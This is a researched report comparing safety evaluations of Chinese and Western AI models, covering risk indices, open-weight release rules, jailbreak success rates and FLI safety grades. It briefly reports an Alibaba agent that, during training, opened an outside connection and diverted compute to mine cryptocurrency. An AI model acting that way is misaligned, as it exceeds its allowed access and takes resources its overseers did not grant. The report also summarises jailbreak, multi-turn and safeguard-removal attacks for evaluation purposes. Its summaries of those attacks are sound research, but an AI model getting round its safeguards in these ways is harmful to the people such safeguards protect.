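Here C is the capability score and S the safety score, both out of 100. A more capable, safer model with C = 80 and S = 90 has a risk score of 80 × 0.1 = 8. A less capable, less safe model with C = 40 and S = 60 has a risk score of 40 × 0.4 = 16, so it looks twice as risky. If both models are open-weight and users can remove much of their refusal training, an assessor might count only half of each safety score. The first model would then score 80 × 0.55 = 44 and the second 40 × 0.7 = 28, which reverses the ranking although neither model has changed. This example is illustrative and doesn't reproduce Concordia's own calculation, but any index of this type involves a similar choice about how much to count safeguards that users can remove.

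By the same arithmetic, the index can rise without developers becoming careless. If S stays at 60 while C goes from 60 to 80, the index rises by a third. Concordia found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, scored far higher on capability than other models and about the same on safety. Much of the index's rise in 2025 therefore probably came from greater capability rather than weaker safeguards, though developers can still be criticized for not improving safeguards to match.

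Concordia partly avoids the problem by also listing the models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. This list doesn't require deciding how much safety offsets how much capability. Most of the models on it were reasoning models.

Training on the questions in a public capability test makes a model look more dangerous on the index than it is, while training on a public set of harmful requests makes it look safer than it is. The index doesn't show whether these errors cancel out.

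Scores also depend on the tester's set-up. Concordia's highest Cybench score for any model was 40. A month later, CAISI published a Cybench score of 73.5% for GPT-5, which Concordia had also tested, at least in biology. The gap could come from the tools each tester gave the model, the number of attempts, the choice of tasks, or refusals that CAISI had got round. A Concordia capability score may therefore understate what a model can do.

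Concordia bases its loss-of-control index partly on honesty, which it regards as an early warning sign because a dishonest model could misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but it does not test whether people could still shut the model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that benchmark results "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). This limitation probably affects the loss-of-control index more than the cyber index, since testers can at least watch a model try to break into a computer.

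Like CAISI's scores, these depend on whether the tester ran the weights or queried the company's service, because the developer's filters apply only to the service. Concordia's first report found that open-weight and closed models were generally on a par in both capability and safety, except in biology, where the open models scored notably lower. An open-weight model can still pose more risk than a closed model with the same safety score, because only the open model's users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

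### Release rules for open weights, written with Zhipu

Concordia has since made that argument itself, together with Zhipu. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to models that anyone can download. Five of the contributors work for Concordia and three for Zhipu. The paper is a companion to Framework 2.0, the second edition of the Shanghai AI Lab framework, and adopts its red and yellow lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control.

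Under Framework 2.0, developers manage yellow-zone models largely by checking who their customers are, filtering requests and answers, and watching how people deploy the model. A developer can no longer do any of these once it publishes the weights, so Tse and colleagues change what each zone permits.

| Zone | Any frontier model, 2025 framework | Open-weight model, 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
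| Green | Routine deployment with monitoring | Full release, if the risk stays acceptable even after users modify the model |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates a release of the weights |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend release; if the weights are already out, rely on hosting platforms and others to limit the harm |

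Open weights also change what a tester should measure. An open-weight model's dangerous capability includes whatever a well-resourced user could draw out by training it further, so the developer should attack its own model before release by retraining it, editing its weights and removing its refusals. Ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound. The cited evidence is fairly strong. A small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. The gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them also grows with the model's size. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to use.

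By that standard, the 2025 tests by Shanghai AI Lab and the scores on Concordia's platform probably understate the risk from open models, unless the testers also removed the models' refusals.

Tse and colleagues describe filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one durable protection, because users can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned. Models trained this way resisted later tampering much better and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering alone isn't enough, though, because a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool.

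The framework is weaker as a standard for holding companies to account. Tse and colleagues say that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones, but they don't say how much lower. They add society's ability to absorb harm to the original three factors, and recommend one overall judgement instead of a test for each factor. The same model could therefore be above the threshold in a country with poor cyber defences and below it in another. This may well be true, but it gives a developer who wants to release a model plenty of room to argue.

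Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already get. Releases that exceed the closed frontier would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below it would need only lighter measures. NIST put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. The testing required for the next GLM model would depend on whether a gap of that size counts as "well below" or roughly level. Lighter measures are also justified only if closed models are a fair baseline. If a closed model has the ability but its developer's filters block most misuse, an open model somewhat behind it can still add a lot of risk. Tse and colleagues concede that small increases can build up over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable.

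They leave loss of control off their list of added risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

The joint authorship bears on Concordia's independence, because Concordia scores models for the public and has now written release rules with a company in the market it scores. The document presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a practical example. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, Zhipu then widened access through its own service, and it released the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Zhipu's staff helped write this account, so it is a self-report, and it gives no results from the partners' tests. However, Zhipu employees have now publicly endorsed the view that a developer should test an open model with its safeguards removed, so an outsider can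 fairly ask the company to show that it did this for GLM-5.3 and will do it for later models.

### CAICT's grades, mostly without names

CAICT has the closest ties to the government and the companies, and publishes the least about individual models. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and involves companies through the AIIA. Ding compared three Chinese safety evaluations and judged CAICT's benchmark the best for regular updates.

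In July 2025 CAICT released ratings of 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, these were detailed assessments of coding models. CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. It published test-by-test results for the two high-risk models without naming them.

Eleven of the 15 coding models received neither of the two safer grades, which suggests that most of them lacked adequate safeguards. The result is less clear evidence about cyber misuse, because a single grade doesn't separate marks lost for writing malware on request from marks lost for writing insecure code by accident.

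Only four models got one of the safer grades, so at least five of Alibaba's nine were medium or high risk. At least two of the six models from Zhipu and DeepSeek combined were too, although either company could have had none. The counts don't show which companies developed the two high-risk models.

Other CAICT findings are hard to use for the same reason. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 showed a 200% surge in harmful output when testers tried to induce it. Like CAISI's ratios, that figure means little without the underlying rates, and several models fit the description. CAICT occasionally names a model. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". A filter on the final answer could miss this content because the model writes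 it before answering. The finding probably has more to do with content rules than with frontier risk.

Concordia AI says CAICT's published benchmark results narrowed in 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models. The original benchmark had also covered harmful content and adversarial attacks. Ding concluded in 2025 that the benchmark had shrunk to little more than hallucinations, but corrected himself after finding the coding assessments in a longer CAICT report.

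CAICT expanded its tests on 10 February 2026 with AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The new version adds tests for AI agents and for uses in fields such as energy, finance and transport, as well as a frontier category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. CAICT's list of subjects is now close to Shanghai AI Lab's, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year cover only part of that list. Concordia could not say when CAICT would test for the frontier risks and publish the results. The first results under the new version concerned agents that run on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many still had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. This matters for anyone relying on the filing rules, which cover what a chatbot writes but not what an agent does.

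CAICT invites companies to register for its 2026 round, tests their models in June and July, and then issues certificates and publicises the results. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register. The certificates should show which companies did well, but a company without one may have failed or may never have applied. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that testing AI for safety was getting harder.

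The testers are also gaining influence over the rules. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, with Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab as chair and Wei Kai of CAICT as a vice-chair. TC260's priorities for the year include grading AI applications by security and assessing the maturity of companies' security capabilities. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. Foreign testers would find it hard to recognise a result that doesn't identify the model tested.

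## Tests by security firms, academics and rival laboratories

Security companies, university groups and rival developers name the models they test, whereas CAICT usually does not. Much of what they have published since January 2025 concerns DeepSeek. Some of these testers sell protection against the flaws they report, and one competes with DeepSeek directly.

### The first tests of DeepSeek R1

Researchers from Cisco, an American networking and security company, and the University of Pennsylvania published their test of R1 on 31 January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Cisco drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. It then ran an automated attack, which found a jailbreak for each of the 50. The test cost less than $50.

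The team ran the same test on five American models, according to SecurityWeek. Futurism reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96% of the requests, almost as many as R1. Capacity reported compliance rates of 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for OpenAI's o1.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Its test can't show this, because it compared finished models, not training methods. Within two months, China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator, had better evidence on how training affects safety. Its researchers gave R1 and the smaller models derived from it extra safety training. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that the models became much safer with no notable loss of reasoning ability. DeepSeek could therefore probably have given R1 stronger refusals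 without losing much of that ability.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a *ChinaTalk* interview on 5 February (Schneider, 2025) that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested for biological weapons risks. The tests check whether a model will produce information about such weapons that people can't find on Google or easily get from textbooks, and Amodei said DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He didn't give the version, the number of questions or any scores. He also said he didn't think the models available then were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next.

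### What 50 prompts can establish

Cisco's attack on R1 succeeded with all 50 requests, but a different 50 might have produced a lower score. If R1 would comply with a share *p* of all such requests under this attack, the chance that all 50 succeed is *p*⁵⁰. That chance is about 1 in 200 if *p* is 90% and about 1 in 13 if *p* is 95%, so the result is quite compatible with a true rate of 95%.

A common way to turn this into a range is the Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* of *n* prompts, the interval runs between the two values of

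(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. When every attack succeeds, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), which for Cisco's test is 50/53.84, or 92.9%. The table applies the formula to four of the models, with the counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Model | Requests it complied with | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 93–100% |
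| Llama 3.1 | 48 of 50 | 87–99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 50 | 24–50% |
| o1 | 13 of 50 | 16–40% |

Cisco's test clearly shows that R1 is weaker than Claude and o1, but it doesn't show a clear difference between R1 and Llama. If Cisco gave R1 and Llama the same requests, their results differed on only two. Even if the two models were equally weak, R1 would do worse on both of those requests one time in four.

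Confidence intervals are widest when the compliance rate is near 50%. A model that complied with 25 of 50 requests could have a true rate anywhere from 37% to 63%. Halving that range takes about four times as many prompts.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the strength of the attack, which matters more here. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute published results from Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark, which also uses HarmBench. R1 scored 0.47 out of 1, so it behaved safely on roughly half of the test. Cisco's attack kept searching until it found a jailbreak for every request, which probably explains most of the difference.

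### What newer models do

Amodei's statement no longer describes DeepSeek's flagship. In May 2026 FAR.AI sent V4-Pro direct requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and the model refused all of them. *Security Stress Test* reports that three fairly simple attacks then succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model did almost as well as usual on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, so its answers to the harmful requests were probably substantive.

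One of the three attacks was a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked unchanged on V4-Pro. This is better evidence of DeepSeek's safety practice than the success rates are, because the company either didn't try a known jailbreak on its new model or tried it and released the model anyway.

Cisco has also tested newer models with a larger sample. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. They used more than 1,000 prompts per model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models*. Attacks that continued over several turns succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model. Large-2, from the French company Mistral, had the highest rate,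 and Qwen3-32B had a rate of 86%, according to Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models*. With a thousand independent prompts, the margin of error on an 86% rate is about two points either way.

There is less independent work on Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), the work of one person, covers honesty, misalignment, refusals and dual-use knowledge. It compares the model on Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, with the published weights on another company's servers, a comparison that government testers have mostly skipped. But Moonshot's version reasoned before it answered and the other copy did not, so a difference between them could come from the reasoning or from the filter.

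### Tests in Chinese and English

China Unicom's researchers complained in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) that most early tests of DeepSeek used English prompts. They built a Chinese benchmark and found safety deficiencies in both R1 and V3. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), Ying, Zheng and colleagues asked the same questions in both languages, using 3,100 test cases based on TC260's security requirements for generative AI. The table shows the share of answers they judged unsafe when no jailbreak was used.

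| Category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Infringing people's rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |

Ying and colleagues report that, averaged across R1 and V3, results were worse in English than in Chinese in every category, by a mean of 21.7 points. The gap was about 40 points for R1 and under four for V3, which did slightly better in English on commercial misconduct. Testing only in Chinese would have made R1 look far safer than it was in English.

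The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek trained R1 mainly to satisfy Chinese content rules when used in Chinese. CAISI's finding that Kimi K2 Thinking was much more heavily censored in Chinese than in English supports this. However, the test categories come from the filing rules, so the results provide little evidence about help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Ying and colleagues also ran five other Chinese models through the Chinese version of the test. Averaged over the four categories, Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B did so 26.6% of the time. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 fell between them, at 9% and 22%. Alibaba therefore had both the safest and the least safe model in the comparison, so testing only one of them would have given a misleading impression of the company. One of the two AI judges that scored the answers was an Alibaba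 model, which might have biased the scores in favour of Alibaba's models. People checked only a sample of the scores.

### The CNAS report of June 2026

In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used results like these to assess the danger that Chinese AI poses to the United States. He relied on public benchmarks, company documents, threat reports and evaluations by CAISI and Concordia AI, and ran no tests of his own. He sorted the risks into military, informational and economic ones. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the work.

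Remler's most useful addition is a comparison of successive models from the same company. On a benchmark of harmful biology questions, the share that Tencent's models refused fell from 98% to 6% when the company moved to reasoning models. ByteDance's fell from 96% to 7%, and MiniMax's from 34% to under 1%. Refusals later recovered. Remler argues that they did so only after public benchmarks had exposed the collapse, and that the companies were patching their models to match published scores. The timing is consistent with this, but ordinary improvement in safety training would produce the same pattern. Tencent and ByteDance released models that had lost nearly all of an earlier protection, which suggests that they didn't compare the new model with the old one or released it despite the result.

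He also gives evidence on whether the models have dangerous knowledge, which is separate from whether they refuse harmful requests. R1 answered 38.6% of the text questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, while human virologists averaged 22.6%. The most rigorous studies of whether AI helps people develop biological weapons have left out Chinese models, and he found no Chinese technical paper that mentioned testing for biological risk.

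Remler's conclusions sometimes go beyond his sources. He writes that Chinese developers "have done nothing to address" biological risks, but he also reports that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking refuse harmful biology questions at high rates. His summary says that "DeepSeek-based" agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, though CAISI measured this on one model, R1-0528, in 2025. His chart of cyber ability combines scores from testers who used different tools, and he acknowledges that better tools raise the scores. His list of the seven leading developers includes Baidu in the summary but ByteDance in the main text.

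### How to judge a test

Cisco's test of R1 used a small sample, but the confidence intervals show it was large enough to support the main finding. The 100% result applies to the original R1 as of early 2025, and DeepSeek has replaced that model several times since. Cisco's post doesn't make clear whether the team queried DeepSeek's service or ran the weights itself, so it is also unclear whether a filter was in place.

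Cisco paid for the test and had a commercial reason to publish it. It sells AI Defense, which tests models for weaknesses in a similar way, and the post advises companies to buy third-party safeguards. But this gives Cisco a reason to report failures in everyone's models, not just Chinese ones, and it has done so. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reported that closed models from American companies in some cases had failure rates as bad as those of the open models.

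Two later tests support Cisco's finding, though its exact figure doesn't deserve much weight. Two months after Cisco, Ying and colleagues attacked the same version of R1 with common jailbreaks and succeeded in most categories 80–90% of the time in Chinese and 85–95% in English. Their co-authors include staff of the security laboratory at 360, a Chinese company that signed the December 2024 commitments, so they had no obvious reason to help an American vendor. CAISI's 94% on R1-0528 is close to both Cisco's and Ying's results, although it concerns a later version and a different set of requests.

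Amodei's claim about DeepSeek is weaker evidence by the same criteria. Anthropic did not publish the test's sample, the model version or the score, and no other group has published a repeat of the test. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China in the same interview. His remark that the models weren't yet dangerous makes him more believable, since it weakened his own case.

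Chinese models can also do well in vendors' tests. In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on standard safety benchmarks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored clearly lower. Ubicloud disclosed that Opus 4.8 helped run the study and write it up. It is hard to tell which way that would bias the results.

### The strongest American models and the others

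Nearly all independent testers find DeepSeek's safeguards weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but they disagree about how DeepSeek's compare with Google's, Meta's and xAI's. The Stanford results that the Future of Life Institute collected in November 2025 show both points. A score of 1 is the safest.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
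| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.40 | 0.84 |

R1 was also the oldest model in the comparison, and DeepSeek had released several others by then. Stanford had not evaluated Zhipu's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison found a much sharper divide among American models alone. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks. They tested 1,000 attacks assembled at random from known techniques and 500 put together by an experienced tester. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's were universal, compared with 18 and 231 against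 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for the other two at more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists at all.

These counts are probably low. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgements on 600 answers, the grader missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2% of the failed ones. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which work better against the strongest safeguards, so a score of zero doesn't mean that Claude or GPT is secure.

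The comparison included no Chinese model. V4-Pro would probably have ranked with Grok and Gemini, because all three attacks in FAR.AI's earlier test succeeded well over 75% of the time, and one of them was already public. This is an inference, since the two tests used different requests. Timm and colleagues did jailbreak V4-Pro and use it to draft many of the harmful requests they put to the American models.

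Other results place Google and xAI in the same range as DeepSeek. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for harmful persuasion, without a jailbreak, while the newest GPT and Claude models almost never did on extreme topics. Cisco tested 15 closed American models, and attacks over several turns succeeded at rates from 7.9% to 88.3%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The highest rate is slightly worse than Qwen3-32B's in the earlier study. Claude and GPT models take the first five places in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, a preliminary table on a University of Toronto site. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 73 points, followed by Grok 4.20 at 71, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 70 and Gemini 3 Flash at 67.

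The order among these companies changes with the test. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* ranked Gemini 3 Pro second on standard safety benchmarks, at 88% to GPT-5.2's 92%, but the same winter Kowal and colleagues found that it complied with nearly all their requests. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on the report's bias test, which does not cover weapons. The tests support saying that DeepSeek lags the two American companies with the best safeguards, but not that it lags American developers as a group. For Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, there are too few comparisons outside government testing to say with much confidence that they lag even those two companies.

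## How the AI Safety Index grades Chinese companies

The AI Safety Index combines evidence such as model tests and pledge checks into a single grade for each developer, using the same scale for Chinese and Western companies. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition in 2024, covering six companies including Zhipu. It added DeepSeek in July 2025 and Alibaba in December 2025, and published a fourth edition in July 2026.

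### How the Institute arrives at a grade

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators. An indicator is a specific question, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find ways round its model's safeguards. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The procedure has six steps:

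1. Institute staff choose the companies, mainly by how their models rank on the public Arena leaderboard.
2. They collect public evidence on every indicator, including model cards, research papers, news reports and outside benchmark results. The cut-off for this edition was 3 June 2026.
3. They send each company a survey on matters that companies seldom publish, such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. The 2026 survey had 35 questions.
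4. They arrange the evidence in grading sheets, one for each domain, and give them to a panel of outside experts.
5. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match the reviewer's expertise, using a written scale.
6. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

The grading scale is absolute, so every company could fail. The Institute doesn't tell reviewers how much weight to give each indicator, so two reviewers can reach different grades from the same information. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed.

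All six domains count equally in the overall score. Only the current harms domain depends much on how the models behave, while the other five depend mostly on what a company has published, signed or told the Institute.

### The Chinese companies through three editions

The table gives overall scores on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
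|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba | Not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |

In July 2025, Zhipu and DeepSeek were the only companies to fail. A year later, DeepSeek failed again, along with the American company xAI and the European company Mistral. Zhipu and Alibaba finished above xAI. The Institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem rather than a regional one.

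Changes in grades between editions are hard to interpret because the number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 and then to 37, the panel went from six reviewers to eight and then seven, and the companies released new models. DeepSeek's grade for information sharing rose from F to C- in five months and then fell to D-, although DeepSeek didn't answer the survey for either of the last two editions. A company's openness could change that quickly, but changes in the panel and the evidence probably explain some of the difference.

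In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek because its employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and the company had helped set standards for them. In July 2026 the Institute listed no progress for DeepSeek. All three Chinese companies also fell to an F on risk assessment, from a D+ for Zhipu and a D for the other two.

### Tracing an F on risk assessment

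The risk assessment domain has six indicators, and the one most directly related to frontier risk is dangerous capability evaluations. The grading sheet groups the evidence for that indicator under five risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems doing AI research on their own, scheming, and manipulation.

The entries for DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max are "Not Mentioned" for all five risks. Zhipu's column for GLM-5 has slightly more information. Zhipu again told the Institute that it had released the same version of the model that went through its final safety evaluations, but the sheet contains no details of those evaluations.

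Under cyberattacks, the sheet lists GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Institute staff noted that this was "not related to risk assessment". Anthropic's column lists the same benchmark among its tests of cyber risk, but Anthropic used the result to judge how dangerous its model was, while Zhipu reported it as a measure of ability. That is a fair distinction when grading a company's practice, though the score is still useful to anyone who wants to know what GLM-5 can do.

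OpenAI's entry for biological and chemical risk is fuller. It lists nine kinds of evidence on GPT-5.5, including 350 unpublished virology questions and tests by CAISI and the outside group SecureBio. It also gives OpenAI's reasons for deciding to treat the model as having "High" capability.

The other five indicators did little to help the Chinese companies:

| Indicator | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
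|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Trials of whether the model helps people cause harm | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Independent review of the company's own evaluations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Outside testing before release | None commissioned | No public mention | No public mention |
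| Rewards for reporting safety flaws | None found | None found | None found |

All but two rows separate the Chinese companies from the rest. The exceptions are independent review of evaluations and human trials on the model under assessment, because no company in the index had either.

Reviewers then compared the whole sheet with the written scale. A D requires "fragmented assessments" with weak methods and no external review, while an F means "no credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". xAI, which had published a few biology, chemistry and cyber scores for Grok 4.1, got a D-. The three Chinese companies and Mistral got an F. Because reviewers don't grade indicators separately, nobody can calculate exactly how much the missing dangerous capability evaluations lowered Zhipu's grade, but an F isn't surprising given how little was on the rest of its sheet.

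### Why the letters don't reproduce the score

The July 2026 domain grades for the five lowest-scoring companies were as follows.

| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | F |
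| Information sharing | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| Average calculated from the letters | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Published score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

An outsider calculating Zhipu's average from its letter grades would count C- as 1.7, D- as 0.7, D as 1.0 and each F as 0. The total is 3.4, which gives an average of 0.57 across six grades, well below the published 0.88.

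The Institute averages the reviewers' numbers before converting them to letters, and it appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66, for instance, is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the scorecard shows a C+. An F can therefore stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7. If three of five reviewers give a company an F for governance and two give it a D, the average of 0.4 appears as an F but still counts as 0.4 towards the overall score.

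If this is how the rounding works, Zhipu's letters could go with any overall score from 0.57 to just under 1.07. The letters add up to 1.9 points less than the published score implies, and rounding in the three domains where Zhipu got a C-, D- or D can account for at most 0.9 of those points. The rest must come from the domains marked F, so at least one reviewer must have given Zhipu a higher grade in at least one of them. Alibaba's gap is small enough that every F could have been unanimous.

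In the July 2026 edition, the Institute grades OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+ in the text but a C in the scorecard. This doesn't affect the numerical scores.

Zhipu's ranking just above Alibaba means very little. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a grade by one step, such as from D to D+, the company's overall score rises by 0.01, which is the whole gap between the two companies. The gap between either of them and DeepSeek is about 40 times as large, so it is much less likely to depend on one reviewer.

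### Where Zhipu and Alibaba earned their points

Zhipu and Alibaba did best on current harms, where their C- was one step below OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's C and three steps above Meta's D-. Four of the nine indicators in this domain are sets of outside benchmarks, and the table shows some of their results. In the last two rows, a lower score is safer.

| Test | GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | Qwen3.6 Max preview (Alibaba) | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) |
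|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety average | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| AIR-Bench, refusing requests that break rules or policies | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Attacks on agents | 75.8 | No result | 90.9 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| Hazardous virology questions | 98.4 | 99.5 | 100 | 84.0 | 42.3 |

Alibaba had the best HELM Safety average of the eight companies with results, and Zhipu had the best AIR-Bench score. In December the Institute had advised Zhipu to do better on benchmarks of system and operational risks. By the following May, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 had scored 0.94 on that part of AIR-Bench, again the highest. Zhipu may have improved its safeguards generally, or it may have trained on the kinds of request in the public test, which Remler suspected several Chinese companies of doing.

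The virology row is the most relevant to frontier risk, and its scores are much worse. On the Institute's scale, 100 appears to mean that a model refused none of the hazardous questions, which would mean all three Chinese models answered nearly all of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models. But a C- for current harms doesn't mean that a model will refuse to help with dangerous biology.

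Some of the benchmark numbers are also questionable. V4 Pro's score of 0.49 on a social bias test, which counts exact matches with the expected answer, lowered DeepSeek's HELM average. Gemini, a leading model, scored 0.00 on the same test, probably more because of the format of its answers than because of bias, and a format problem could have lowered DeepSeek's score too. DeepSeek improved at refusing harmful requests, from 0.47 for R1 to 0.68 for V4 Pro.

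Reviewers also considered privacy, incidents and military use. In early 2025, DeepSeek left a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, open on the internet. It secured the database within about half an hour of a warning from the security company Wiz but never replied to Wiz. During training, an Alibaba AI agent opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught the activity, and its researchers described it in a paper. Reviewers thought the company had "properly addressed" the incident and gave it credit for the disclosure. This is sensible, because a company that lost points for every problem it reported would have a reason to keep quiet.

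Zhipu and Alibaba each received a D- on safety frameworks even though neither had published one. Reviewers raised their grades slightly because both companies have dedicated safety teams. The Institute listed Zhipu's framework as published in November 2025 but wrote in July 2026 that Zhipu had none. The later statement followed another round of research and is consistent with the Institute's advice, in every edition since July 2025, that Zhipu publish one. Zhipu's Seoul promise is therefore better recorded as not kept, at least as of June 2026.

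The companies' signatures on the December 2024 commitments had little effect on their grades. One reviewer called such commitments "generic and used only as a reference". The grading sheet also quoted a clause from the July 2025 revision as if the three companies had accepted it, although that revision names no company signatories.

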